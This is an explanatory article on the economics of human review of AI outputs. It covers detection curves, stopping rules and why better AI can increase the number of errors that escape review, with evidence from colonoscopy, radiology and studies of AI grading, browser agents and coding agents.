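# How human effort catches AI errors: diminishing returns in the review of model outputs

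## How a reviewer decides how hard to check an AI output

Human review of AI output is the checking a person does after an AI system produces a piece of work, such as a letter, a block of code, an image label or a reading of a scan, and before anyone relies on it. Review is one part of what researchers and lawmakers call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Usually nobody specifies what the oversight should consist of, so the reviewer tends to decide how much checking is enough.

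Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. In a survey of workers by the research group Epoch AI, respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor revisions, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. Light editing is weak evidence of light checking, since a careful reader who finds nothing wrong also leaves the text alone. Epoch AI also warns against treating its 66% figure as a direct measure of quality.

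In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh recounts a conversation with an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI tools. The assistant told her that she has caught enough problems to set time aside for thorough checking. Suppose she is checking an AI-drafted itinerary for a two-day trip. She can spot a meeting that starts before the flight lands in a minute's reading. She can check whether the flight still runs in five minutes on the airline's website. She has to phone someone to find out whether the client has moved offices since the AI's information was current. At some point she stops checking and sends the itinerary on.

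Reviewers find it hard to know when to stop checking. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Feigh's remark that "when to stop verification is less obvious" than when a piece of one's own writing is done, because the worker cannot tell in advance whether anything is wrong, let alone what to look for or where. In a simple model from economics and computer science, the reviewer weighs the value of the errors that a little more checking would probably catch against the effort it would take, and stops when the two are equal.

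### The quantities in the model

Two recent papers present nearly the same model. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) applies it to annotators, who label data with an AI's help. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies it to professionals who can hand a task to an AI and then verify the result.

The AI error rate, p, is the probability that an output is wrong before anyone checks it. If one itinerary in ten contains a mistake, p is 10%. Effort, e, is the time or attention the reviewer spends checking one output. Both papers measure it on a scale from 0, where she sends the draft on unread, to 1, her most thorough check. The detection curve, q(e), is the probability that she catches and corrects an existing error at that level of effort. Huang and colleagues set q(0) = 0, since nobody catches an error in a text they have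 not read. Yin and colleagues set q(1) = 1, so a check at full effort catches every error. The effort cost, c(e), is the burden of checking on the reviewer, in time, money or fatigue.

An error reaches the reader only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it. If the AI gets an output wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who spends effort e catches the error with probability q(e), the escaped-error rate is p(1 − q(e)) per output, and the share of outputs that end up correct is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). For example, if the AI gets one itinerary in ten wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, two itineraries in a hundred go out with an error.

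The detection curve is concave, so each further unit of effort adds less to the chance of catching an error than the one before. People find the easy errors first. They notice a meeting that clashes with a flight on a first reading, and the errors that remain are harder to see. Huang and colleagues connect the curve's shape with the speed-accuracy trade-off that psychologists observe in many tasks, and with the theory of random search. That theory is the source of the exponential curve q(e) = 1 − exp(−k·e), which several models of checking use.

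The burden of checking is convex, meaning that each further unit of effort adds more to it than the last. Huang and colleagues attribute this to what a reviewer does as she goes deeper. Early checks catch obvious errors with little effort, while later ones require recomputing a figure independently, comparing it with an outside source or consulting an expert. Her time also becomes more valuable as she continues, because the first ten minutes may come out of a slack morning while the last ten delay work that somebody is waiting for.

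Neither shape necessarily holds. A reviewer who opens a long contract may need twenty minutes to understand its structure before she can catch any errors, so her detection curve would start flat and steepen later. Huang and colleagues relaxed both assumptions and found that the reviewer's choices became less smooth, but the paper's main conclusions held.

### Where checking stops

Let B be the reviewer's gain from catching an error. In the simplest case, B is the loss she avoids. Huang and colleagues add the reward for a correct result to the penalty she escapes, multiply the sum by the chance that her correction is right, and subtract the cost of redoing the work. An error is therefore worth less to catch if it is expensive to repair or if she would probably replace it with another error.

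The expected net gain from effort e is then

p·B·q(e) − c(e).

Consider a small increase in effort. It raises the chance of catching an error by q′(e), the slope of the detection curve at that point. The increase pays off only if there is an error to catch, which happens with probability p, and each catch is worth B. Against this stands the extra cost, c′(e). As long as the expected return is larger than the cost, she should go on. The best effort is the one at which

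p·B·q′(e) = c′(e).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI is wrong 10% of the time and that catching an error saves the assistant 200 minutes of trouble. If another minute of checking would raise her chance of catching an error by 8 percentage points, it would save her 0.10 × 200 × 0.08 = 1.6 minutes on average, so she should keep checking. Once another minute would add only 5 points, it would save one minute on average, which is no more than it takes, so she stops even though she knows errors may remain.

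Concavity and convexity guarantee that there is only one stopping point. As effort rises, the left side of the equation falls because the detection curve flattens, and the right side rises because each further bit of checking is more burdensome than the last, so the two can cross at most once. Yin and colleagues use the same fact in their proofs, where the slope of the worker's payoff can pass through zero only once. Below the crossing point the reviewer gains by checking more, and above it she gains by checking less, so the crossing point is her best choice. If the left side is still larger at e = 1, the two sides never meet and the reviewer checks as thoroughly as she can.

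The lines can also fail to meet at the other end. If

p·B·q′(0) ≤ c′(0),

the very first unit of checking costs at least as much as it returns. Every later unit returns less and costs more, so no amount of checking is worthwhile and the best effort is zero. Rearranged, the condition gives the checking threshold, the AI error rate below which a reviewer does best not to check at all: p = c′(0) / (B·q′(0)). Suppose the assistant's first minute of reading catches 20% of errors, and keep the other numbers as they were. The threshold is then 1 / (200 × 0.20), or 2.5%. She should read the drafts of an AI that errs 4% of the time and send on unread those of an AI that errs 2% of the time.

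This argument depends heavily on concavity. The contract reader whose first twenty minutes catch nothing would pass the test for zero effort, but she might still gain from an hour's work. She would have to compare the total gain from that hour with the total effort it takes.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models how a rational person chooses between accepting an AI's answer and working out their own. In the model, people accept the AI's answer even when their own would more probably be right, as long as the gap in accuracy is smaller than the cost of the effort divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If thinking the problem through costs the equivalent of 5 dollars and being right rather than wrong is worth 100, a person who judges the AI's accuracy correctly will defer to it unless their own answer is more than 5 percentage points more likely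 to be correct.

The condition for the best effort implies that a reviewer puts in more effort when the error rate or B is higher, because each unit of checking is then more valuable. The condition depends only on the product of the two, so cutting the AI's errors to a tenth has the same effect on the reviewer's effort as cutting her stake in catching each error to a tenth. This is why keeping paid annotators attentive becomes expensive as AI improves. Effort falls if checking becomes harder overall and rises if it becomes easier, for example when each claim links to its source.

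A more skilled reviewer may spend either more or less time checking an output. She finds errors faster, so she gets more from her first minutes, but she may then have few errors left to find. Huang and colleagues assume that she catches a larger share of the errors in either case.

A reviewer decides how hard to check based on how often she believes the AI errs, which may differ from its true error rate. Lijo (2026) proves in *Counting the Bandages* that a lower believed error rate never leads to more checking, whatever the shape of the detection curve. Over-trust, the belief that the AI errs less often than it does, therefore reduces checking or leaves it unchanged, while the number of errors to be caught stays the same. Feigh describes AI as an intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, which suggests why the belief matters so much. When an output gives few clues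 about where it needs scrutiny, the reviewer has to rely on her general impression of how often the AI is wrong.

### An illustration in which escapes rise before they fall

A better AI makes fewer errors and also gives the reviewer less reason to look for them. A worked example shows that the reviewer's drop in effort can outweigh the gain in accuracy. The functions in the example were chosen to keep the algebra short, and nobody has estimated them from real reviewers.

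Let the detection curve be q(e) = 2e − e², which rises from 0 at no effort to 1 at full effort and flattens on the way. Let the cost be c(e) = C·e²/2, where C sets how expensive checking is, and let B be ten times C. The slopes are q′(e) = 2(1 − e) and c′(e) = C·e. Putting them into the condition for the best effort gives

p·B·2(1 − e) = C·e, or 20p(1 − e) = e,

and therefore

e = 20p / (1 + 20p).

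The chance of missing an error is 1 − q(e) = (1 − e)², which equals 1/(1 + 20p)². Multiplying by p gives an escaped-error rate of p/(1 + 20p)². The reviewer's total expected loss, from both her effort and the errors she misses, is 10p/(1 + 20p) in units of C.

| AI error rate (p) | Best effort (e) | Share of errors caught, q(e) | Escaped errors, as a share of all outputs | Reviewer's total loss, in units of C |
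|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 99.2% | 0.41% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 88.9% | 1.11% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 75.0% | 1.25% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 30.6% | 0.69% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 3.9% | 0.10% | 0.01 |

In 10,000 outputs, an AI that is wrong half the time makes 5,000 errors. The reviewer checks every output carefully, and about 41 errors get through. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes only 500 errors, but the reviewer puts in little more than half as much effort, and 125 get through. There are a tenth as many errors, but the chance of missing each one is about thirty times higher (25% instead of 0.8%), so about three times as many get through. The reviewer's incentives are the same in both cases, since B and C don't change between rows.

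Escapes peak at an error rate of exactly 5%. Below that, the chance of missing each error keeps rising, but it cannot exceed 100%, so it rises too slowly to offset the falling number of errors. The AI's error rate has to fall from 50% to 0.5%, a hundredfold drop, before escapes return to their starting rate of 0.41%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer catches about one error in 26, and nearly all the reliability of the final product comes from the AI.

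The reviewer has made no mistake in any of this. She knows the error rate in every row, and her total loss falls at each step down the table because she values the effort she saves more than she minds the additional errors. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited capacity between doing each project well and doing more projects. When the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always improves the joint performance of the two. When the worker overestimates the AI, there is a range over which a more capable AI worsens it. This is consistent with the table, where a reviewer with accurate beliefs lets more errors through, because Qi and Wang measure the total output that the worker is trying to maximise. That corresponds to the table's last column, which improves throughout. Someone who only receives the finished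 outputs sees the increase in errors shown in the escape column.

How far does the pattern depend on the particular curves? The condition for the best effort can be rewritten as a formula for escapes:

p(1 − q(e)) = c′(e) / (B·h(e)), where h(e) = q′(e) / (1 − q(e)).

h(e) is the rate at which further effort finds an error that has survived all the checking so far. When the AI improves, the reviewer puts in less effort. The last unit of checking then becomes less burdensome, which tends to reduce the number of errors that escape review, but if h(e) also falls, that tends to increase it. In the worked example, h(e) is 2/(1 − e), which becomes very large as effort approaches its maximum, so a reviewer who relaxes from near-complete checking gives up a lot of detection for each unit of effort she saves.

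With the exponential curve, h(e) is a constant, k, so the escaped-error rate rises and falls with the cost of the last unit of effort. If that cost is constant too, the rate stays flat as the AI improves, as Lijo shows, until the AI is good enough that the reviewer stops checking. If the cost is convex, escapes fall as the AI improves, and the paradox disappears. It returns with the simplest curve that Yin and colleagues use in their illustrations, q(e) = e, with cost proportional to e². If B is again ten times C, the reviewer checks at full effort and misses nothing as long as the AI errs at least 10% of the time. Escapes rise to 2.5% of outputs at an error rate of 5%, then fall to 0.9% at an error rate of 1%.

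On both curves that produce a hump in escaped errors, a thorough enough check catches every error. If a reviewer can catch nearly every error by trying hard, her catch rate can fall a long way when she stops trying hard. If even the most diligent check misses a fair share of errors, better AI is less likely to make the final product worse. We would need measurements to know which description fits real reviewers.

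### When someone else bears the loss

B is the reviewer's own gain from catching an error. The full loss from a missed error, L, is often much larger. If the itinerary sends the executive to the wrong building, the assistant faces an awkward conversation and an hour of rebooking, but the company may lose the client. The organisation wants the reviewer to choose effort so that p·L·q′(e) = c′(e). She instead chooses it so that p·B·q′(e) = c′(e), and because B is smaller than L, she stops checking sooner.

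The error rate and the stake affect the reviewer's effort only through their product, so a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss checks exactly as much as one who bears all of it but believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. In the worked example, suppose L is ten times B and the AI errs 5% of the time. The organisation would want an effort of 0.91, which would leave undetected errors in 0.04% of outputs. The reviewer chooses 0.50, which leaves them in 1.25%.

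In office work, reviewers normally seem to have only a partial stake in catching errors. Lijo writes that the consequences of a missed error fall on "someone, often someone else". Lockey and Gillespie describe how unevaluated AI output creates extra work for the colleagues who must find and correct its errors. They cite Deloitte Australia, which apologised for an A$440,000 report for the federal government that contained multiple AI-generated errors. The errors damaged the firm's reputation and left the government with a flawed report, but any individual who might have caught them with another day's checking stood to bear only a fraction of either loss.

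Huang and colleagues assume in their model that the institution values a correct result more, relative to the effort it takes, than the worker does. In the settings they use for their plots, getting the result right is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort against that value. The numbers are illustrative, but a gap in this direction is plausible wherever a salaried worker has a fixed working day. Organisations can widen the gap by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, which give reviewers a reason to spend less time checking. Gaube and colleagues list such targets among the obstacles to effective oversight.

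A similar gap can exist between a firm's losses from an error and society's. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that firms which deploy unverified AI agents keep the gains but spread the risk across society, so skipping verification becomes rational for each firm. They propose liability rules that make the firm bear that risk. In the model, liability raises B towards L, and the firm decides how much more to check.

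Firms can verify AI outputs too much as well as too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which owners choose how much AI capacity to run and how intensively to verify it, at a cost that rises with the square of the intensity, as in the worked example. When firms do not share a common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification from the level that owners choose privately would raise welfare. When firms share a common risk, the same cut might not raise welfare, because verification then also makes losses less likely. Shifting spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not. This result applies to firms that choose capacity and verification together. An individual reviewer with a draft in front of her will still check it less than her employer would like if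 the employer bears most of the loss.

The gap also affects whether the more accurate AI in the table is better overall. When the AI's error rate drops from 50% to 5%, the reviewer saves effort worth about 0.29C per output, but an additional 0.84 errors per hundred outputs get through. If she bears the whole loss from those errors, the saved effort is worth more than the additional loss. If she bears less than roughly 29% of it, the additional loss is greater, and the organisation and its reviewer, taken together, are worse off than with the less accurate AI.

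### What the model leaves out

Real reviewers sometimes raise false alarms, marking a correct output as wrong, and then spend time on needless repairs or introduce errors of their own. The simple model leaves this out because its reviewer can only improve an output. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who needs less evidence will catch more errors but also interrupt more good work. False alarms become a bigger problem as AI improves. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly flags 2% of the correct outputs. She makes 50 real catches and raises 198 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes time or introduces errors, the case for checking weakens well before the AI error rate falls to the simple model's threshold.

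Measuring effort as a single number also ignores the differences between kinds of checking. Reading for sense, recalculating a total and telephoning a hotel catch different errors, so ten more minutes of one can't replace two minutes of another. Organisations add other kinds of checks, often done by other people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from the work of developers who watch for problems across many outputs, and from that of compliance officers who enforce rules. A monthly audit may still catch an error that the person at the screen missed. The model also assumes that errors are not placed deliberately, but an error that someone or something has placed to avoid notice will be where reviewers look least.

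Time is also missing from the model. In it, the fortieth draft of the day takes no more effort to check than the first, although people are poor at staying vigilant through long stretches of passive monitoring. A reviewer can improve with experience, as she learns where a particular AI tends to go wrong and looks there first. But if she stops checking, she no longer sees the errors that would prompt her to start again. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it outperforms them.

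Huang and colleagues extend their model in several ways. A limit on the reviewer's time can make thorough checking impossible, however valuable it would be. When tasks differ in difficulty, the boundaries between good and bad outcomes become less sharp, but the overall pattern holds. A worker who overestimates the AI delegates more, and AI assistance then lowers the quality of the work in a wider range of cases.

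The escaped-error rate is measured per output, and AI tends to increase the number of outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are very harmful, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

*Flow-by-Flow* also notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the model, the detection curve q(e) depends on effort alone, so a reviewer who looks equally hard has the same chance of catching an error whether errors appear in every second output or in one out of a thousand. If the inspectors' pattern holds for AI errors, improving the AI lowers the chance of catching each remaining error even when the reviewer's effort stays the same, and requiring her to spend a fixed number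 of minutes per output would not be enough to maintain the detection rate.

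## What people catch when they check scans, AI grades and AI agents

In the model, the detection curve rises with effort and gradually flattens. Testing this on people requires measuring both how hard each reviewer looked and how much they found. Medicine has the best records of both, because hospital systems log the time doctors spend on an examination and later tests often show whether they were right. Studies of people checking AI outputs more often record only the share of errors caught, which gives one point on the curve at an unknown level of effort.

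Radiologists have measured their error rates for decades. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday rate at 3–5% of reported examinations. In 60–80% of the errors, the radiologist missed an abnormality that was visible in the image. These figures suggest that some errors survive competent checking, but they don't show whether five more minutes would have helped. In one experiment that Brady cites, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' readings and 32% of their own.

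### Time and detection in colon examinations

Colonoscopy provides the closest thing to a measured detection curve. A doctor guides a camera to the far end of the colon, then inspects the lining for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) while withdrawing the camera. Withdrawal time measures effort, and success is usually measured by the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This detection rate is roughly the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the chance of catching it, so among doctors who see similar patients, it rises and falls with q(e).

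Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,780 colonoscopies from seven Israeli units in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*. Doctors found adenomas in 36.5% of the slowest quarter of examinations and in 7.7% of the fastest quarter. Part of that gap reflects the time it takes to remove growths rather than more careful looking. To separate the two, the researchers timed each of 107 doctors only in examinations where the doctor found no growth and took no sample. They then sorted all 26,793 of these doctors' procedures by the doctor's average inspection time.

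| Quarter of procedures, by the doctor's inspection time | Average inspection time (minutes) | Patients with an adenoma found | Gain per extra minute (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 3.62 | 14.2% | – |
| Second | 5.56 | 20.9% | 3.4 |
| Third | 6.86 | 23.0% | 1.6 |
| Slowest | 8.59 | 22.1% | −0.5 |

The first two extra minutes were associated with a gain of nearly seven percentage points, and the next three with a gain of about one. The dip in the last row is probably noise, because the figures rise throughout when averaged over doctors instead of procedures (14.6%, 21.0%, 22.2% and 23.6%).

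Khader and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve to the recorded withdrawal times. On that curve, the gain per extra minute grows from 1.5 percentage points at four minutes to 3.9 at about eight, then shrinks to 1.2 at fifteen. This is weak evidence that returns to inspection increase over the first eight minutes, because the recorded times include the removal of growths and so partly reflect how long treatment takes.

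Radiologists look for the same growths on CT scans. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) studied seven radiologists at two English hospitals. They estimated the time for each of 4,862 readings from the gap between one signed-off report and the next, and measured each radiologist's speed on the scans he or she called normal. Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% higher polyp detection rate. Since the average detection rate was 10.3% and the analysis used rates in per cent, the 1% is probably a percentage point, which would mean about a tenth more polyps for a sixth more time. Later tests confirmed the slower readers' positive reports about as often as those of faster readers, so the slower readers did not find more polyps by using a looser standard for flagging them. The analysis fitted a straight line to only seven radiologists, so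 it cannot show whether the gains shrink as reading time increases.

A comparison between radiologists also can't show that the extra time caused the extra detection. A radiologist who reads slowly may also be more conscientious, have better training or see different patients. If conscientious radiologists both take longer and know where to look for polyps, telling a faster colleague to slow down would lengthen the readings but add few detections. NEJM Clinician raises the same doubt about colonoscopy, where longer withdrawals may be "simply markers for more-thorough mucosal examinations".

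*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) describes a hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per examination did not increase over 23,910 colonoscopies. The doctors may have spent the extra time without looking any harder. However, most examinations already met the target before the policy, so even a real benefit would have raised the average only a little.

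Randomised trials are better evidence because they assign at random how long the doctor looks. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which four highly skilled endoscopists examined 200 patients, withdrawing the scope over either three minutes or six, and then repeated the examination with a six-minute withdrawal. The first pass missed 48% of adenomas at three minutes and 23% at six. Three minutes therefore caught 52% of adenomas, and three more added 25 percentage points.

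These figures closely fit the exponential curve q(e) = 1 − exp(−k·e). On that curve, each further three minutes leaves the same fraction of the remaining adenomas unfound, so a miss rate of 0.48 after three minutes implies 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23 after six. The detection speed, k, is about 0.24 per minute, or an average of about four minutes to find an adenoma. The second pass must have missed some adenomas too, so the true miss rates were higher, but a rough correction for this changes the fit little.

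The curve fits longer examinations less well. It predicts that going from six minutes to nine would raise detection by about 16%. In a trial of 1,027 patients that Khader and colleagues cite, doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of patients with a six-minute minimum and 36.6% with a nine-minute minimum, an increase of 35%. A meta-analysis of three trials found an increase of 23%. The Hospitalist reports that nine-minute withdrawals also missed fewer adenomas than six-minute ones in a Chinese trial. Extra time therefore increases detection over this range. The returns appear to shrink, though perhaps more slowly than the exponential curve implies.

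Minutes are an imperfect measure of effort, however. Obaro and colleagues found that radiologists confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first scans they read in a day and in 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At one hospital the radiologists sped up as the day went on. At the other, the study reports the same decline even though radiologists spent as long on late scans as on early ones, so tired readers seem to find less in the same time. Differences between individuals are even larger. Of the 44 doctors in the colonoscopy data who averaged between six and eight minutes, the least successful found adenomas in 10.2% of patients and the most successful in 41.3%. Across all the doctors that Khader and colleagues timed, differences in inspection time explain only 19% of the variation in detection.

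### Catch rates for AI outputs

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI grades a teaching video wrongly. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had shifted some of the AI's scores by two points or more on a five-point scale, which gave them 26 valid planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but they weren't told that some scores had been changed.

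The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught larger errors more often, with rates of 29% for two-point errors, 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors. Dong and colleagues do not relate these rates to the time or attention the experts spent, so more effort might have raised the 44% a lot or barely at all.

Extra effort would not have helped with every mistake. In one video, the narrator said DNA was copied at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video unaided, and one said they did not know enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. If a reviewer would not recognise an error even after an hour, their detection curve levels off below 100%. Such ceilings make it less likely that a better AI will lead to more missed errors.

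People who supervise an AI agent have more steps to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps as text and screenshots. Participants left the wrong result in place in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

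These are escaped-error rates, p(1 − q(e)), so they combine the agent's mistakes with the reviewer's. In six attempts at the aquarium task, for example, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of the three arrived at the correct answer. All six errors count as escaped because q(e) includes only errors that the reviewer both catches and corrects.

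### What the reviewer checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what reviewers did as well as what they caught. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made an automated check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

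They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory automated check in 65 of the 71 cases, and whether they fixed the defect depended mostly on where they directed that checking.

In one task, an agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues call the first two checks generic and the third task-relevant.

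In 23 cases participants did only generic checks. In 40 they tested something that the task's requirements gave them reason to worry about. Of those 40 cases, 35 produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 the participant recognised it. Five participants had the evidence on their screens but misread it. Twenty-six of the 40 cases (65%) ended in a fix, compared with 2 of the remaining 31. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so some of the advantage of task-relevant checks may come from the skill of the people who thought of them.

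Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who found a defect then spent time repairing it, so these averages, like the raw colonoscopy times, don't show how detection changes with time spent checking. Comparing the two halves of the study is more informative. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second half they did extra checks in 91% of cases, compared with 92% before, yet they recognised 54% of the silent defects, up from 31%. They may also have learned the tasks' style, but they did not improve by checking more often.

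Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar when they gave the browser agent's supervisors three kinds of summary of its work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people identified 39% of wrong answers and took about seven minutes per answer. With a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot, they identified more (52%) in less time (about five minutes). With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65% in nine minutes. Users who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows them that process. People used each format on different tasks and only 12 took part, so the ranking is tentative.

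Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the best features into a new interface and compared it with the original in a study of another 12 people. Those who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271 with the original. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% against 73%. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. Many had checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In terms of the model, the new interface made checking faster without clearly raising the detection curve.

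Knowing what to look for can help a reviewer more than any plausible amount of extra time. Brady cites a study of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists who re-read the images without knowing the later findings saw signs of cancer in 41% of them, while those who knew the findings saw signs in 75%. The second figure is inflated by hindsight, which reviewers don't have. But a checklist of an AI's typical mistakes gives them a little of the same knowledge in advance.

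### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which vision researchers call the low-prevalence effect. The finding goes back to laboratory experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, in which volunteers searching images for target objects missed far more of them when few images contained one. Most CT scans of the colon are also normal, which Obaro and colleagues mention as a known cause of reduced vigilance.

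The effect can arise in two ways. Searchers who rarely find anything may give up sooner, which the model already covers as a drop in effort. Or they may look just as long but require stronger evidence before they call something a target. In that case q depends on the AI error rate, p, as well as on effort.

A reviewer can sensibly demand more evidence before flagging an output when errors are rarer. Suppose her suspicion after checking an output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for correct outputs and 2 for wrong ones. She flags everything above some cut-off, and missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% of outputs are wrong, her best cut-off is 1.32, at which she catches 75% of the errors and wrongly flags 9% of the correct outputs. If the AI improves until only 1% are wrong, her best cut-off rises to 2.15, at which she catches 44%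 of the errors and wrongly flags 1.6% of the correct outputs. She looks equally hard in both cases, but a fivefold drop in the AI's errors only roughly halves the errors she misses, from 1.2% of outputs to 0.6%.

Errors were common in the studies of AI outputs above. The coding agent's first version was wrong in four of six tasks, half of the answers in the final browser-agent experiment were wrong, and Dong and colleagues originally altered 34 of the 120 AI grades. None of these studies varied the error rate, so they do not measure the low-prevalence effect for AI errors. If the effect is nearly as strong for AI errors as in other visual searches, the same people would catch a smaller share of the errors from an AI that errs once in a hundred outputs.

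### How effort responds to stakes and to the AI's quality

The model predicts that people check harder when more depends on the result, when checking is easy and when they expect to find errors. Two earlier experiments tested parts of this. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with suggestions from an AI. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's explanation was easier to verify, or when a correct answer paid more. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI tools of different quality for assessing job applications. Recruiters with the better tool put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. This matches the worked example, in which a drop in human effort outweighs the AI's gain in accuracy, but over-trust in the better tool would also have produced this result.

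The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding-agent study describe their own behaviour similarly. One said they would check a high-stakes task more, but "these tasks felt low stakes". In interviews before the experiment, another regular AI user described examining a system's work at first, then letting it work unchecked once it was doing well. These are self-reports, not measurements of effort, but they refer to both quantities that the model multiplies together, the stake and the believed error rate.

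The order of the tasks gives a rough test of the second quantity. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure plausibly raises a person's estimate of how often the agent errs, and a success lowers it again. The result fits the model but doesn't support it much, because only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure, and across all the tasks participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

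The model's stopping rule also requires the reviewer to know roughly how much her checking has achieved, and the programmers mostly did not know this. They were nearly as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one. They were better at comparing their own efforts. Sixteen of them caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. A reviewer may therefore be able to tell that she checked this draft less carefully than the last one without knowing whether she checked it enough.

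### When a little checking is worth almost nothing

Diminishing returns have a theoretical exception. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard model of signal detection in which the chance of catching an error is

q = 1 − Φ(a − b√I).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. I is the amount of evidence gathered, which is proportional to the number of inspection steps, and b is the size of the error. The square root appears because averaging n independent observations divides the noise by √n. The reviewer flags an output when her suspicion passes the cut-off a. The permitted false-alarm rate determines this cut-off, which is 1.28 if she may flag 10% of correct outputs, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

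The teaching-video results fit this formula closely. With 10% false alarms, a is 1.28. If b is the size of the planted error in points and √I is 0.35, the formula predicts catch rates of 28%, 41% and 55% for errors of two, three and four points. The experts caught 29%, 41% and 55%. This is a small test, with three figures from a pooled group of 12 people, but only √I was adjusted to fit them.

In the next table, b is 1 and the evidence increases in equal steps. With no evidence, the reviewer can only flag outputs at random, so the share of errors she catches equals the false-alarm rate.

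| Evidence (I) | Errors caught with 10% false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 76.4% | 37.2% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 87.9% | 54.9% | 26.1% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 79.8% | 52.9% |
| 12 | 98.5% | 87.2% | 64.6% |

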